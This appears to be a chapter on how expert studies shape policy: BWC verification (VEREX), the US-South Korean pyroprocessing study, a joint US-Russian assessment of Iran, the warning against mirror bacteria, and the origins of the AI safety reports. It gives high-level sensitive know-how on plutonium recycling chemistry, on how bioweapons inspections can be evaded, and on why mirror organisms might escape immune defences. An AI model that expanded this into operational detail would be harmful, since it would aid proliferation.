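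The convention's ban on biological weapons is hard to police. Article I prohibits agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden organisms, so the same flask of anthrax bacteria is legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons programme. Accounting for material, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium, does not help much because bacteria multiply, and a single vial can grow into a stockpile within weeks.

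In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while the United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange annual reports on relevant laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many never sent one. Before the members' next conference, the UN's disarmament research institute published a paper that discussed openness as a way to verify compliance and deter violations (UNIDIR, 1991).

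The Third BWC Review Conference met in Geneva from 9 to 27 September 1991, according to its *Final Document* (1992). Many members wanted to negotiate a verification system, but the American government doubted that any system could catch a determined cheat. They compromised on a study of verification "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The United States could accept this without conceding that verification was possible, while the others could hope that a favourable report would lead to negotiations. Eisenhower's 1958 proposal had been ambiguous in much the same way.

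The experts had to adopt their report by consensus, but a simple majority of the convention's members could then call a conference to consider it. A few reluctant governments could therefore weaken the report's wording but could not block a conference that the majority wanted.

### Twenty-one measures and six criteria

The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired VEREX, which held four sessions in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993. Forty-two countries attended the third session, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran and Iraq. Iraq was concealing its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors at the time. Edward Lacey, a verification official at the American arms control agency, led the US delegation, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1993).

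VEREX's *Report* (1993) classed 12 of the measures as off-site and the other nine as on-site. Off-site measures included monitoring scientific publications and trade data, requiring governments to declare their facilities, watching from satellites and taking samples outside a facility's fence. On-site measures included interviewing staff, inspecting equipment, auditing records, taking samples, giving workers medical examinations and leaving instruments or observers in place. Individual delegations had suggested the measures, and listing them did not imply endorsement. A rapporteur acting in a personal capacity drafted an evaluation of each measure, and the whole group then discussed and adopted it.

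The mandate supplied six criteria. The table applies them to declarations and on-site sampling.

| Criterion | Declarations | On-site sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and quality of information | A baseline picture of a country's biological work, but only as accurate as the government makes it | Can identify an organism precisely, but usually not how much of it a site holds |
| Telling prohibited from permitted work | Poor alone, since no government would declare a weapons programme | Can reveal an undeclared organism, but a negative result does not rule out a violation |
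| Resolving doubts about compliance | Regular reports establish a pattern for judging unusual events, but gaps create new doubts | Laboratories can repeat a disputed test, but the organism's identity may not reveal its purpose |
| Technology, equipment and staff | A database, translators and expert assessors | Trained samplers, portable equipment and reference laboratories |
| Cost, law, safety and organisation | Cheap if narrowly focused, though a central office might be necessary | Simple tests are cheap, but a dedicated laboratory could be very expensive, and inspectors may need vaccines |
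| Effects on research, industry and commercial secrets | Depends on what companies have to report | Analysis could reveal valuable information, and sampling could contaminate a product |

VEREX also borrowed the concepts of sensitivity and specificity from medical testing. The *sensitivity* of a measure is its chance of detecting a violation, and its *specificity* is its chance of raising no alarm when there is no violation. Specificity matters a great deal when violations are rare. If one laboratory in a thousand is making weapons, a test that wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent laboratories will flag about 20 of them for every laboratory that is making weapons.

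The rapporteur for declarations, Annabelle Duncan of Australia, rated their sensitivity as low and their specificity as reasonably high. A false declaration is mainly useful when something else contradicts it, for example when a government omits a plant that others already know about. Duncan also warned that declarations would be uneven, because a country that regulates its drug companies closely already has the information, while a country with little regulation might struggle to produce it. Some proposed contents, such as the names of laboratory staff, were risky to publish because those people could become targets for terrorists or animal rights activists.

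The evaluation of on-site sampling, by Patrice Binder of France, dealt mostly with practical trade-offs. Inspectors would ideally know beforehand which organisms to look for, because no single test could identify everything. They would also need reference samples from the surroundings, since some dangerous organisms, including anthrax, occur naturally in soil. Killing the microbes in samples before they left the site would make them safer to transport but would rule out some tests. Using the company's own equipment would protect its secrets and save money, but inspectors and the company might then disagree about the results.

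VEREX had a little practical evidence on whether inspections would expose commercial secrets. The Netherlands and Canada had carried out a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had held a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the inspections had not compromised confidential information. They also found that inspectors worked more efficiently when the plant had declared its activities in advance. The trials showed that companies could safely admit friendly inspectors, but they were much weaker evidence about inspectors from a rival country or about a plant that was hiding something.

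### What combinations could add

VEREX agreed that no single measure could be relied on to distinguish conclusively between prohibited and permitted activity. It then considered combinations of measures. Twenty-one measures allow 210 pairs and more than two million possible sets, so the group chose five examples, such as declarations with information sharing and visual inspection. It asked whether the measures in each combination achieved more together than the sum of what they achieved separately, and stressed that none of the five was a proposal for a treaty.

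Declarations and sampling can strengthen each other. If a company declares that a plant makes a certain animal vaccine, inspectors know which organisms and equipment to expect and can concentrate on whatever does not fit. Their visit also tests whether the declaration was honest. But a government can defeat both measures by not declaring a secret plant, because inspectors will not know where to take samples. It can also make a weapon from the same organism as its vaccine, so that the declaration and the sample both appear consistent with vaccine production. Combining measures helps most when they fail for different reasons. VEREX acknowledged that some limitations would remain and that combining measures could make some of them worse.

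UN inspections in Iraq soon tested verification in practice. Iraq claimed that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed, and the inspectors who visited in 1991 could not show otherwise. They later learned that Iraq had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents. The inspectors had needed trade data as well as site visits to uncover the program. Even so, the process took four years, and the inspectors had much stronger powers than any peacetime treaty was likely to grant.

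VEREX concluded that "some of the potential verification measures would contribute to strengthening the effectiveness" of the convention. Governments that wanted a verification system could quote this sentence, while those that did not could quote the group's admission that it had been difficult to assess accurately whether all 21 measures were feasible and effective. Both quotations were fair, because the experts had not estimated how large a weapons programme any combination of measures would detect, or how often. The test-ban experts of 1958 had specified a detectable size, a yield of five kilotons.

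Governments wanted different things from verification. VEREX had found no method that would catch a careful cheat with high confidence, but several of the measures looked worthwhile if the aim was to make cheating riskier and suspicious activities easier to question.

### From a technical report to a protocol

A majority of members asked for the BWC Special Conference, which met in September 1994. In a conference working paper, delegates noted that this was their first opportunity to weigh political considerations alongside the technical findings. One speaker said the report showed that a verification regime was possible, even allowing for legitimate commercial concerns. The conference created an Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument.

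VEREX probably deserves some credit for this decision. Many governments already wanted negotiations before the study began, but the study gave them an agreed text to start from and a procedure for calling a conference. Its effect on American policy is less clear. On 27 September 1993, three days after the experts finished, President Clinton's administration announced that it would promote more transparency at facilities that could make biological weapons. The experts' work, which American officials had followed for months, may have influenced this policy, but so may the recent change of president.

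The negotiations covered much more than VEREX had studied. Pearson notes in *Article VII Measures* that the Ad Hoc Group also had to consider measures to implement Article X, which promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological technology for peaceful purposes. Developing countries wanted this promise to limit the export controls they faced. Exporting countries wanted to keep the controls, so the verification system became part of a bargain over trade.

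Talks began in January 1995, with Tóth again as chair. The BWC Ad Hoc Group (1996) listed the papers from its fourth session, including a South African one about which facilities should be subject to declarations and inspections. VEREX had left this question open, and negotiators took years to answer it. In March 2001 Tóth produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would require governments to declare certain facilities, including some that worked on defence against biological weapons. A new international organisation would visit a random selection of the declared facilities and could investigate suspected violations.

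### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador to the talks, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text, even with amendments. He argued that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. He said it would also put American biodefence research and commercial secrets at risk, and could weaken export controls.

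Mahley objected to the general design as well as the details. The negotiators had relied on what arms control specialists call the traditional approach, which Dando and Whitby (2025) describe as declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention used the same approach, and in 2010 Mahley called that treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the protocol talks because so many delegations had taken it as their model. A militarily useful stock of chemical weapons generally requires large quantities of material. A biological weapons programme can start with very little and use ordinary equipment, so inspectors could visit every declared site while the programme ran somewhere else.

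Supporters of the protocol replied that it was not meant to guarantee detection. A government that wanted to cheat would have to lie in its declarations, keep its story consistent during visits and risk an investigation, none of which it faced under the existing convention. They also pointed out that a host could limit what inspectors saw, and that American negotiators had themselves pressed for less intrusive visits. Malcolm Dando and Graham Pearson were prominent among these supporters. Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, was defending an approach he had helped to develop when he co-led VEREX's work on combinations.

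The American argument was strongest on detection, where it agreed with VEREX's findings about single measures. It was weaker on commercial secrets, because the trial inspections had gone well. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and, from commercially available parts, a small plant that could have produced germs. American officials said the work was defensive. The report gave both sides more to argue about on biodefence, because the work explained why American officials feared visits and why other governments might want them.

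Mahley judged the protocol against the goal of reliable verification, while its supporters compared it with having no checks at all. The other members were unwilling to finish the protocol without the United States, and the negotiations stopped. That December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the convention's review conference adjourned for a year. The members later settled for annual meetings where they exchanged views but did not negotiate.

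### A new working group

The members returned to verification in December 2022, when their ninth review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven subjects, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, and cooperation under Article X. The group's mandate allows it to consider "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result, whereas a majority was enough to follow up VEREX's report.

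In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the members to use the political opening rather than dwell on technical details. Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

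The United States gave a presentation in Geneva that December but did not supply the details, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by a longtime observer of the meetings. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their annual reports and to flag worrying research. When he turned to verification at the end, he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea. AI might well help inspectors compare declarations with trade data and publications, but it would still need honest data, and it could not determine from a laboratory's equipment what the staff intended to do with it.

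The working group failed to finish its report in 2025 and scheduled three more sessions. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives a daily account of the August 2026 session. The draft report would create an open-ended group to develop measures on compliance and verification. The American delegation raised questions about the term "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. By the last day, delegates had agreed on nearly all of the list of topics the new group could discuss. An earlier draft included possible "methods, procedures and techniques", much the same subject that VEREX had studied in 1992.

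Talks on a scientific advisory mechanism have gone further. In August 2025 the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, based his proposal on the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Experts would serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. A review group would report to the members every year and could create temporary groups on particular subjects. The members still have to settle how the consensus rule would apply, how to balance the experts by region and gender, and what to do about experts who hide a conflict of interest.

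A standing body could at least keep the technical evidence up to date. VEREX worried that laboratories might fail to identify genetically modified organisms, but analysts can now sequence the whole genome of an organism in a sample, often within a day. This has made sampling much more powerful, though they still cannot tell from a genome why someone grew the organism.

After the August session, the convention's secretariat calculated that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft. But agreement on each paragraph is provisional until the members accept the whole report, and the remaining text includes some of the oldest disputes, particularly over sanctions and export controls. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and in August the United States opposed letting donors other than member states pay into a fund for technical cooperation.

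The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*, and the next review conference is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic, but warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding" and members would be back where they were in 2021.

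## Small studies by two countries or by independent scientists

A small group can work faster and write more bluntly than a conference of forty governments, but it then has to persuade somebody in power to listen. American and South Korean state laboratories spent ten years studying a way to recycle reactor fuel, and their governments have released few of the findings. Six Americans and six Russians took a little over a year to assess Iran's missiles and advised the US government to drop a defence project. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their profession not to create a kind of organism that some of them had been trying to make.

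### South Korea's case for pyroprocessing

By 2021 South Korea had more than 17,500 tonnes of spent reactor fuel, according to KED Global, a business news service, and local opposition had delayed plans for a central storage site. Since 1997 the state-funded Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has been developing *pyroprocessing*, which recycles spent fuel in baths of molten salt. Under its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, South Korea needed American consent to use the method on American-origin fuel. The agreement was due to expire in 2014, and the South Korean government wanted its replacement to include long-term consent like that given to Japan.

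In January 2010 American officials agreed to what a South Korean vice foreign minister called a feasibility study by experts "prior to the negotiation", according to the Arms Control Association's *South Korean Reprocessing*. By the time the Joint Fuel Cycle Study began in 2011, the plan had changed to a ten-year study alongside the negotiations, which would have to end long before the study did.

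*Engineering Scale Pyroprocessing Activities in the United States* (Fredrickson and Yoo, 2023) describes how pyroprocessing works. Ordinary spent fuel is a ceramic, uranium oxide. Operators lower it into molten lithium chloride at about 650°C and apply an electric current, which removes the oxygen and leaves metal. They move the metal to a second bath, a mixture of lithium and potassium chlorides at about 500°C. There a current carries uranium through the salt and deposits it on an electrode, while plutonium and the other elements heavier than uranium collect in the salt. The operators then extract these heavier elements together with some uranium, as an alloy. They do all of this by remote control in shielded cells, which are filled with dry argon because the salts and metals react with air and moisture.

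The alloy is meant to fuel sodium-cooled reactors, which can burn plutonium and similar elements that would otherwise be stored as waste. South Korea has no such reactors in service, so it would have to develop them as well as the recycling plant.

### Whether pyroprocessing is reprocessing

A conventional reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and produces purified plutonium. In pyroprocessing, the plutonium stays mixed with other elements. South Korean officials argued that this made the method more resistant to proliferation, and some supporters said the product was too hot and radioactive to use in a weapon.

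The American government's position changed. *Why joint US-South Korean research on plutonium separation raises nuclear proliferation danger* (von Hippel and Kang, 2022) reports that in 2001 Argonne National Laboratory, which had developed the technology, persuaded a White House task force that the plutonium was too impure for weapons. The Bush administration then allowed research with KAERI. But in March 2011 Richard Stratford, the State Department official responsible for nuclear cooperation agreements, announced that the Energy Department now held that "pyroprocessing is reprocessing. Period. Full stop." According to Horner's *Pyroprocessing Is Reprocessing*, Stratford explained that the techniques had advanced until the product was dangerous. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration let South Korea carry out the full process with spent fuel. The South Korean paper *An Analysis of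 Constraints on Pyroprocessing Technology Development in ROK* (2023) attributes this refusal to American non-proliferation policy, which it considers stricter towards South Korea than towards Japan.

The physics supports Stratford. Most of the radiation from spent fuel comes from fission products, the fragments of split atoms, and pyroprocessing removes most of them, so the alloy is easier to handle than the original fuel, though still hazardous. A government that owned a pyroprocessing plant could also purify the plutonium further. The fuel cycle evaluation of 1977 to 1980 had found the same weakness in other ways of keeping plutonium mixed with other materials. Hwang Yongsoo, a researcher at KAERI itself, told the Pulitzer Center that making a low-yield bomb from the product might take a long time but "it can be done". Fredrickson and Yoo of Idaho National Laboratory, an American partner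 in the joint study, call pyroprocessing "clearly a reprocessing technology".

Inspectors would also find a pyroprocessing plant harder to monitor than a conventional one. In a conventional plant, they can measure the incoming plutonium by sampling a tank of well-mixed liquid. In a pyroprocessing plant, the plutonium is spread among solid fuel, molten salt, metal, scraps and residues stuck in the equipment. Plutonium makes up about 1 per cent of typical spent fuel, so a plant that treated 100 tonnes of fuel a year would handle about a tonne of plutonium. A measurement error of 1 per cent would be about 10 kilograms, more than the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency counts as enough for a bomb.

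None of this determines whether South Korea should have the technology. An American official who trusted South Korea could accept Stratford's definition and still approve its use there, as the United States has consented to conventional reprocessing in Japan.

### Twenty-six kilograms of fuel

Argonne, Idaho National Laboratory and KAERI carried out the joint Korea-US research on spent nuclear fuel reprocessing. Kim Bong-su's *Official Approval of Korea-US Joint Research Report on Spent Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* lists the US State and Energy Departments and South Korea's science and foreign ministries among the agencies on the steering committee. The study therefore had official backing and access to nuclear material that private researchers lack.

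The partners planned an Integrated Recycle Test in Idaho that would follow the South Korean process as closely as possible, using fuel from a commercial power reactor. They had to use what was available instead, including mixed plutonium and uranium fuel from an American test reactor and some fuel from two early power reactors, one in Belgium and one in Illinois. They treated about 26 kilograms in nine runs, made new fuel samples with the recovered plutonium, and irradiated the samples in a reactor. The test was good evidence that the chemistry works from start to finish on a small scale, but weak evidence about the cost of a commercial plant or how well inspectors could monitor one, since 26 kilograms is between one and two millionths of South Korea's stock. Even the largest American pyroprocessing programme, which treats a different kind of fuel, averaged only about 200 kilograms a year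 between 1996 and 2023.

The study was supposed to compare several ways of dealing with spent fuel, but South Korea would support work only on pyroprocessing, according to the Arms Control Association. A study of pyroprocessing alone could show that it works without showing that it is needed, because the obvious alternative is to leave the fuel in steel and concrete containers until a permanent repository is ready.

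In September 2021 the South Korean science ministry announced that the steering committee had approved the ten-year report. Some newspapers reported that the findings favoured pyroprocessing and that commercial development would follow. The ministry denied this, saying that the report recorded the research and proposed further work but drew no conclusion about feasibility. Outsiders could not check because the two governments did not publish the report. The partners worked under an agreement on transferring sensitive nuclear technology, and Fredrickson and Yoo write that details of the second salt bath are especially sensitive. This explains some of the secrecy, but not why the governments could not release a cost comparison.

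Von Hippel and Kang saw leaked pages and accused the laboratories of "deliberate blindness" to the economic and proliferation problems. As a White House official in the 1990s, Frank von Hippel had been responsible for the decision to end American research on breeder reactors, which use the same kind of fuel. His objection to the choice of authors does not depend on the leak. Argonne had invented the technology and KAERI had spent decades on it, so both were judging their own work.

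That same month the South Korean government appointed a nine-member committee to review the research. On 27 December it approved more research but did not decide whether to build a demonstration plant. A senior American official expected the two governments to need at least three or four more years, according to Law in Action's *The Secret Nuclear Weapons Capabilities of States*.

The study had its main effect on policy before it produced any results. Negotiators had reached a stalemate over South Korea's demand for the same rights as Japan, so they extended the old agreement by two years. In 2015 they signed a new one that did not give South Korea advance consent to the full process. Because the joint study was still under way, the South Korean government could tell voters that the question was open, and the American government did not have to refuse outright. Without the study, the two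 governments might have found another way to postpone the argument.

### From the joint study to the 2025 summit

After President Trump met the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, in Gyeongju on 29 October 2025, a joint fact sheet said that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" South Korea's civil enrichment and reprocessing. The full sentence, quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025), makes this support subject to American law and the existing cooperation agreement. Under that agreement, South Korea still needs American consent for both activities, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026) explains. The South Korean government wants standing approval instead.

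The joint study, which did not cover enrichment, probably had little effect on the promise. The fact sheet came out of a summit between the two presidents, who also agreed that South Korea could build nuclear-powered submarines. The governments also described the aim simply as reprocessing, the word South Korean officials had tried for years to avoid.

Turning the promise into an agreement has been slow. Delegations met in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026, but at the end of October a South Korean official said that nobody had scheduled a second round, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026). By then pyroprocessing was holding up a memorandum on 200 billion dollars of South Korean investment in the United States, Kim Seon-min (2026) reported in the South Korean news site Newsway. The Americans wanted to link a reprocessing project to the investment, and the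 two sides also disagreed about which country's reactor design to use.

On 29 October 2026 an American official told reporters in Seoul that he saw opportunities for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing, and noted that the United States and South Korea had long conducted joint fuel-cycle studies. He added that "there are a lot of issues" still to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. This counts as a citation on the scale of policy effects, since the official mentioned the history of cooperation but no results.

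Governments still appear to use joint studies to put off decisions. Ellen Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium*, describes the nuclear agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed on 22 July 2026, under which any enrichment in Saudi Arabia depends on a two-year joint feasibility study. The next day President Trump added a political condition, saying the agreement would take effect only if Saudi Arabia also normalised relations with Israel.

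### American and Russian experts on Iran

In 2007 the EastWest Institute (EWI), a think tank based in New York, brought together senior Americans and Russians to see whether their countries' experts could jointly assess Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The Bush administration was planning to put ten missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, which it described as a defence against Iran. Russian officials doubted that Iran posed such a threat and suspected that the system was aimed at their own missiles. *EWI's 2009 U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Iran* (2009) reports that most outside experts thought a joint study would be impossible.

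The six Americans included the physicist Richard Garwin, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Theodore Postol, a missile specialist, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They and their six Russian colleagues were private experts writing for publication, so they had to rely on open information, which was plentiful. International inspectors, for example, had already published the size of Iran's uranium stock, about a tonne of low-enriched material in February 2009. But the inspectors could not tell them whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the experts acknowledged in their report that this was unclear.

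The institute published the report on 19 May 2009. The table sets its estimates beside what happened up to the middle of 2025.

| Capability | Estimate in 2009 | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Simple nuclear device | One to three years after a decision to build it | No known device, so the estimate remains untested |
| Nuclear warhead for a missile | About five years after that | No known warhead |
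| Missile carrying 1,000 kilograms for 2,000 kilometres | Six to eight years | In 2017 Iran displayed the Khorramshahr, for which it claimed that range with a heavier load |
| Nuclear-armed intercontinental missile | 10 to 15 years | No known flight test of an intercontinental missile |

The first two estimates come from the EastWest Institute's *Iran Could Make Nuke in 1 to 3 Years, Experts Say* (2009), the third from its *Iran missile threat not seen in six years*, and the last from Satellite Today (2009).

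The missile estimates look sound in hindsight, if Iran's claims for the Khorramshahr are roughly true. The day after the report came out, Iran tested a solid-fuel missile with an advertised range of about 2,000 kilometres. That range alone is not enough for critics to prove that the experts had been complacent, because a missile flies further with a lighter load, and an early nuclear warhead is heavy.

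The nuclear estimates are harder to assess because they start from a decision Iran is not known to have made. Headlines that Iran could have a bomb "in 1 to 3 years" omitted this condition. The estimates also went out of date as Iran improved its enrichment plants. Inspectors reported in May 2025 that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. In June, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

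In *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential*, the experts also concluded that even if a long-range threat emerged, the planned missile defence interceptors "would not provide a dependable defense against it", in a passage quoted by the Czech campaign site Ne základnám, and they advised against deploying them. Critics of such systems commonly object that interceptors meet their targets in space, where there is no air to slow a light decoy, so a warhead and a balloon can travel together and look much alike. Satellite Today noted that Pentagon officials had heard claims that the system would fail and rejected them. Both Postol and Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, were known critics of American missile defence before they joined the team. The conclusion would have been more persuasive if the team had included an engineer who believed in the system and had still reached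 agreement.

### The missile defence decision of September 2009

On 17 September 2009, four months after the experts had recommended it, President Obama cancelled the sites in Poland and the Czech Republic. Their recommendation may have influenced his decision, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

The study got close to policy decisions, which most private studies do not. In February the team presented its main conclusions to General James Jones, Obama's national security adviser, and to Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister. Jones had been one of the study's leading supporters before he joined the government. William Perry, a former American defence secretary, reviewed the conclusions.

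But Obama was already sceptical. In April he had said he would go ahead only with a system that was proven and cost-effective, and his administration was conducting its own review of missile defence. A press report quoted in Hot Air's *U.S.-Russian team* (2009) said the study could "further dampen" the administration's enthusiasm, which implies that its enthusiasm was already limited. Obama also had intelligence agencies to estimate Iran's progress, and he cited the advice of his defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

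The official explanation also differed from the experts' argument. Obama and his officials agreed that Iran's long-range missiles were developing slowly, but said that its short- and medium-range missiles were advancing faster than expected. They therefore replaced the planned system with smaller interceptors that could be deployed sooner, first on ships and later on land. The experts had concluded that Europe faced no imminent missile threat. If their report had shaped the decision, Obama would probably have announced a pause rather than a different system.

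The study therefore reached the right people and may have made Jones more confident about cancelling the original plan, but there is no good evidence that it changed the outcome. A memorandum from the administration's review that relied on the joint estimates would be good evidence that it did.

The study may have had more effect on how the two governments worked together. In July 2009 Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, directed their own experts to analyse missile threats jointly. The study was not the only cause, because according to its foreword Lavrov and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had already recognised the value of joint assessments. Official cooperation did not end the dispute, and Russia soon objected to the replacement system as well.

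### Biologists who warned against their own project

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of most of them. Its DNA twists to the right, and it builds proteins from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms in the laboratory. A *mirror bacterium*, in which every such molecule was reversed, would in principle work just as an ordinary one does, but nobody has made one.

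On 12 December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. They worked in nine countries and published a 300-page technical report alongside the article, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, where several of them worked. The group included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist whose laboratory had been working towards a mirror cell, as well as immunologists, ecologists and two Nobel laureates. Two of them later wrote for Think Global Health that the group estimated somebody could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years.

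The authors had no organism to test, so they reasoned from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and mirror molecules. The later steps of their argument depend on the earlier ones.

The first is that a mirror bacterium could find food. Most natural sugars and proteins would have the wrong handedness for it to digest, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and ordinary gut bacteria can grow on them. Engineers could also give a mirror bacterium the means to use natural sugars, or make a mirror version of a species that lives on light, carbon dioxide and minerals.

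Immune systems might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors whose shapes fit particular bacterial molecules, and a reversed molecule may not fit. To start a strong antibody response, the body usually has to cut up a bacterium's proteins and show the pieces to other immune cells, but its enzymes cannot easily cut mirror proteins. In experiments with mice, mirror proteins have produced little or no antibody response. A mirror bacterium would lack toxins shaped to attack human cells, but it might be dangerous without them, because bacteria that are harmless to most people can kill patients with severely weakened immune systems simply by multiplying.

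Plants and animals also rely on defences that recognise molecular shapes, so the same bacterium might infect many species. In soil and water it would escape the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, because a virus needs its host's machinery to reproduce. Many of the microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting it.

A mirror bacterium could therefore spread even if it grew slowly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary soil bacterium multiplies by 10 per cent a day while viruses and predators kill 10 per cent, so its population stays level. A mirror bacterium that multiplied by only 4 per cent a day but lost 2 per cent would double about every 35 days and increase more than a thousandfold in a year, until it ran short of food or space. The danger depends on whether the mirror bacterium's death rate falls further below that of ordinary bacteria than its growth rate does.

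Doctors might be able to treat some infected people, since certain antibiotics have no handedness and chemists could make mirror versions of others, but nobody could treat a forest or an ocean that way. Stanford University (2024), where four of the authors worked, reported their warning of "irreversible ecosystem disruption".

### Objections and the response since 2024

Uncertainty grows with each step in a chain like this. If each of five steps had an 80 per cent chance of being right, and the steps were independent, the chance that all five were right would be about 33 per cent. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, acknowledged that they did not have enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience. But even a chance of irreversible catastrophe much smaller than one in three would justify the paper's recommendation.

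A stronger argument is that several defences do not depend on handedness. Skin would still keep most bacteria out, and immune cells kill partly with simple chemicals such as hydrogen peroxide, which would damage mirror molecules too. The first mirror cell would also probably be feeble and survive only in a laboratory. These points make an early accident less likely to end in disaster. They are less reassuring about later work, when somebody might make the organism hardier, deliberately or to make it easier to study.

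Another objection is that a ban so far in advance could stop useful work. Mirror molecules make promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so the authors opposed creating the organism but not making the molecules. It is harder to decide which steps in between to allow. A mirror ribosome, which builds proteins, would help chemists manufacture such drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

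Biologists can safely test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins or checking whether predatory microbes can digest them. The results could raise or lower the estimated risk. But nobody can directly test the group's strongest claim, that a mirror bacterium could spread across the world, without creating such a bacterium.

Some of the authors arranged meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore so that other scientists could examine their findings. In February 2025, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to gene splicing fifty years earlier, urged that mirror life not be created. Later that year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Neither recommendation is binding on governments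 or laboratories.

The clearest effect so far is on the researchers. Some of those best able to build a mirror bacterium have given up the goal and asked funders not to support it. Their own analysis changed their minds, so their decision is stronger evidence of influence than a statement from people who had never wanted to build one. The effect could easily be undone, because it depends on other laboratories making the same choice for decades.

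### Speed, candour and official standing

The speed of these studies depended on more than their size. The fuel study involved only two countries but took ten years, partly because experiments with spent fuel are slow and partly because neither government was in a hurry for an answer. The Iran experts and the biologists had no sponsor who would benefit from delay, and they did not need permission to publish.

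That freedom also allowed them to give advice. In the verification study for the Biological Weapons Convention, government experts from more than forty countries could agree only that some measures would help, whereas the biologists could advise against building the technology they assessed. But a convener who chooses a dozen people can also leave out those who would disagree, and readers may never learn what those experts would have said. The EastWest Institute's team included prominent critics of missile defence, who concluded that it would not work, whereas the biologists' group included people who stood to lose a research programme by signing. That makes the biologists' agreement more convincing. The laboratories in the fuel study, by contrast, stood to gain more work from a favourable report.

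Official standing gave the fuel researchers access to plutonium and the shielded cells needed to handle it, which the others could not get. It also gave their governments control over what the public learned. The Iran team had no official standing and relied on personal connections, above all with Jones, who left the White House in 2010.

The biologists needed governments less, because only a few laboratories are close to being able to make a mirror cell and a few funders pay for most of the work. Scientists can therefore do much of what the group asked without a law or a treaty, but this will get harder as the techniques become cheaper and more laboratories acquire them.

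## Reports that review the research on AI

Two international groups of scientists now assess AI for governments by reviewing published research. The International AI Safety Report series grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with a preliminary report in July. Neither group makes new measurements, and both leave testing to others, such as the government institutes that now test AI systems jointly. Both concluded that AI was advancing faster than people could measure or govern it. The United States is not listed among the governments that nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report, and it voted against appointing the UN panel.

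### From Bletchley Park to a second edition

In November 2023 the British government invited other governments, including those of the United States and China, to an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The governments wanted a shared scientific account of the most capable AI systems, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, agreed to chair the work. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) the following January. A yearly report soon looked too slow, so the team added two short updates, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November.

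The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025. It narrowed its scope to risks that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

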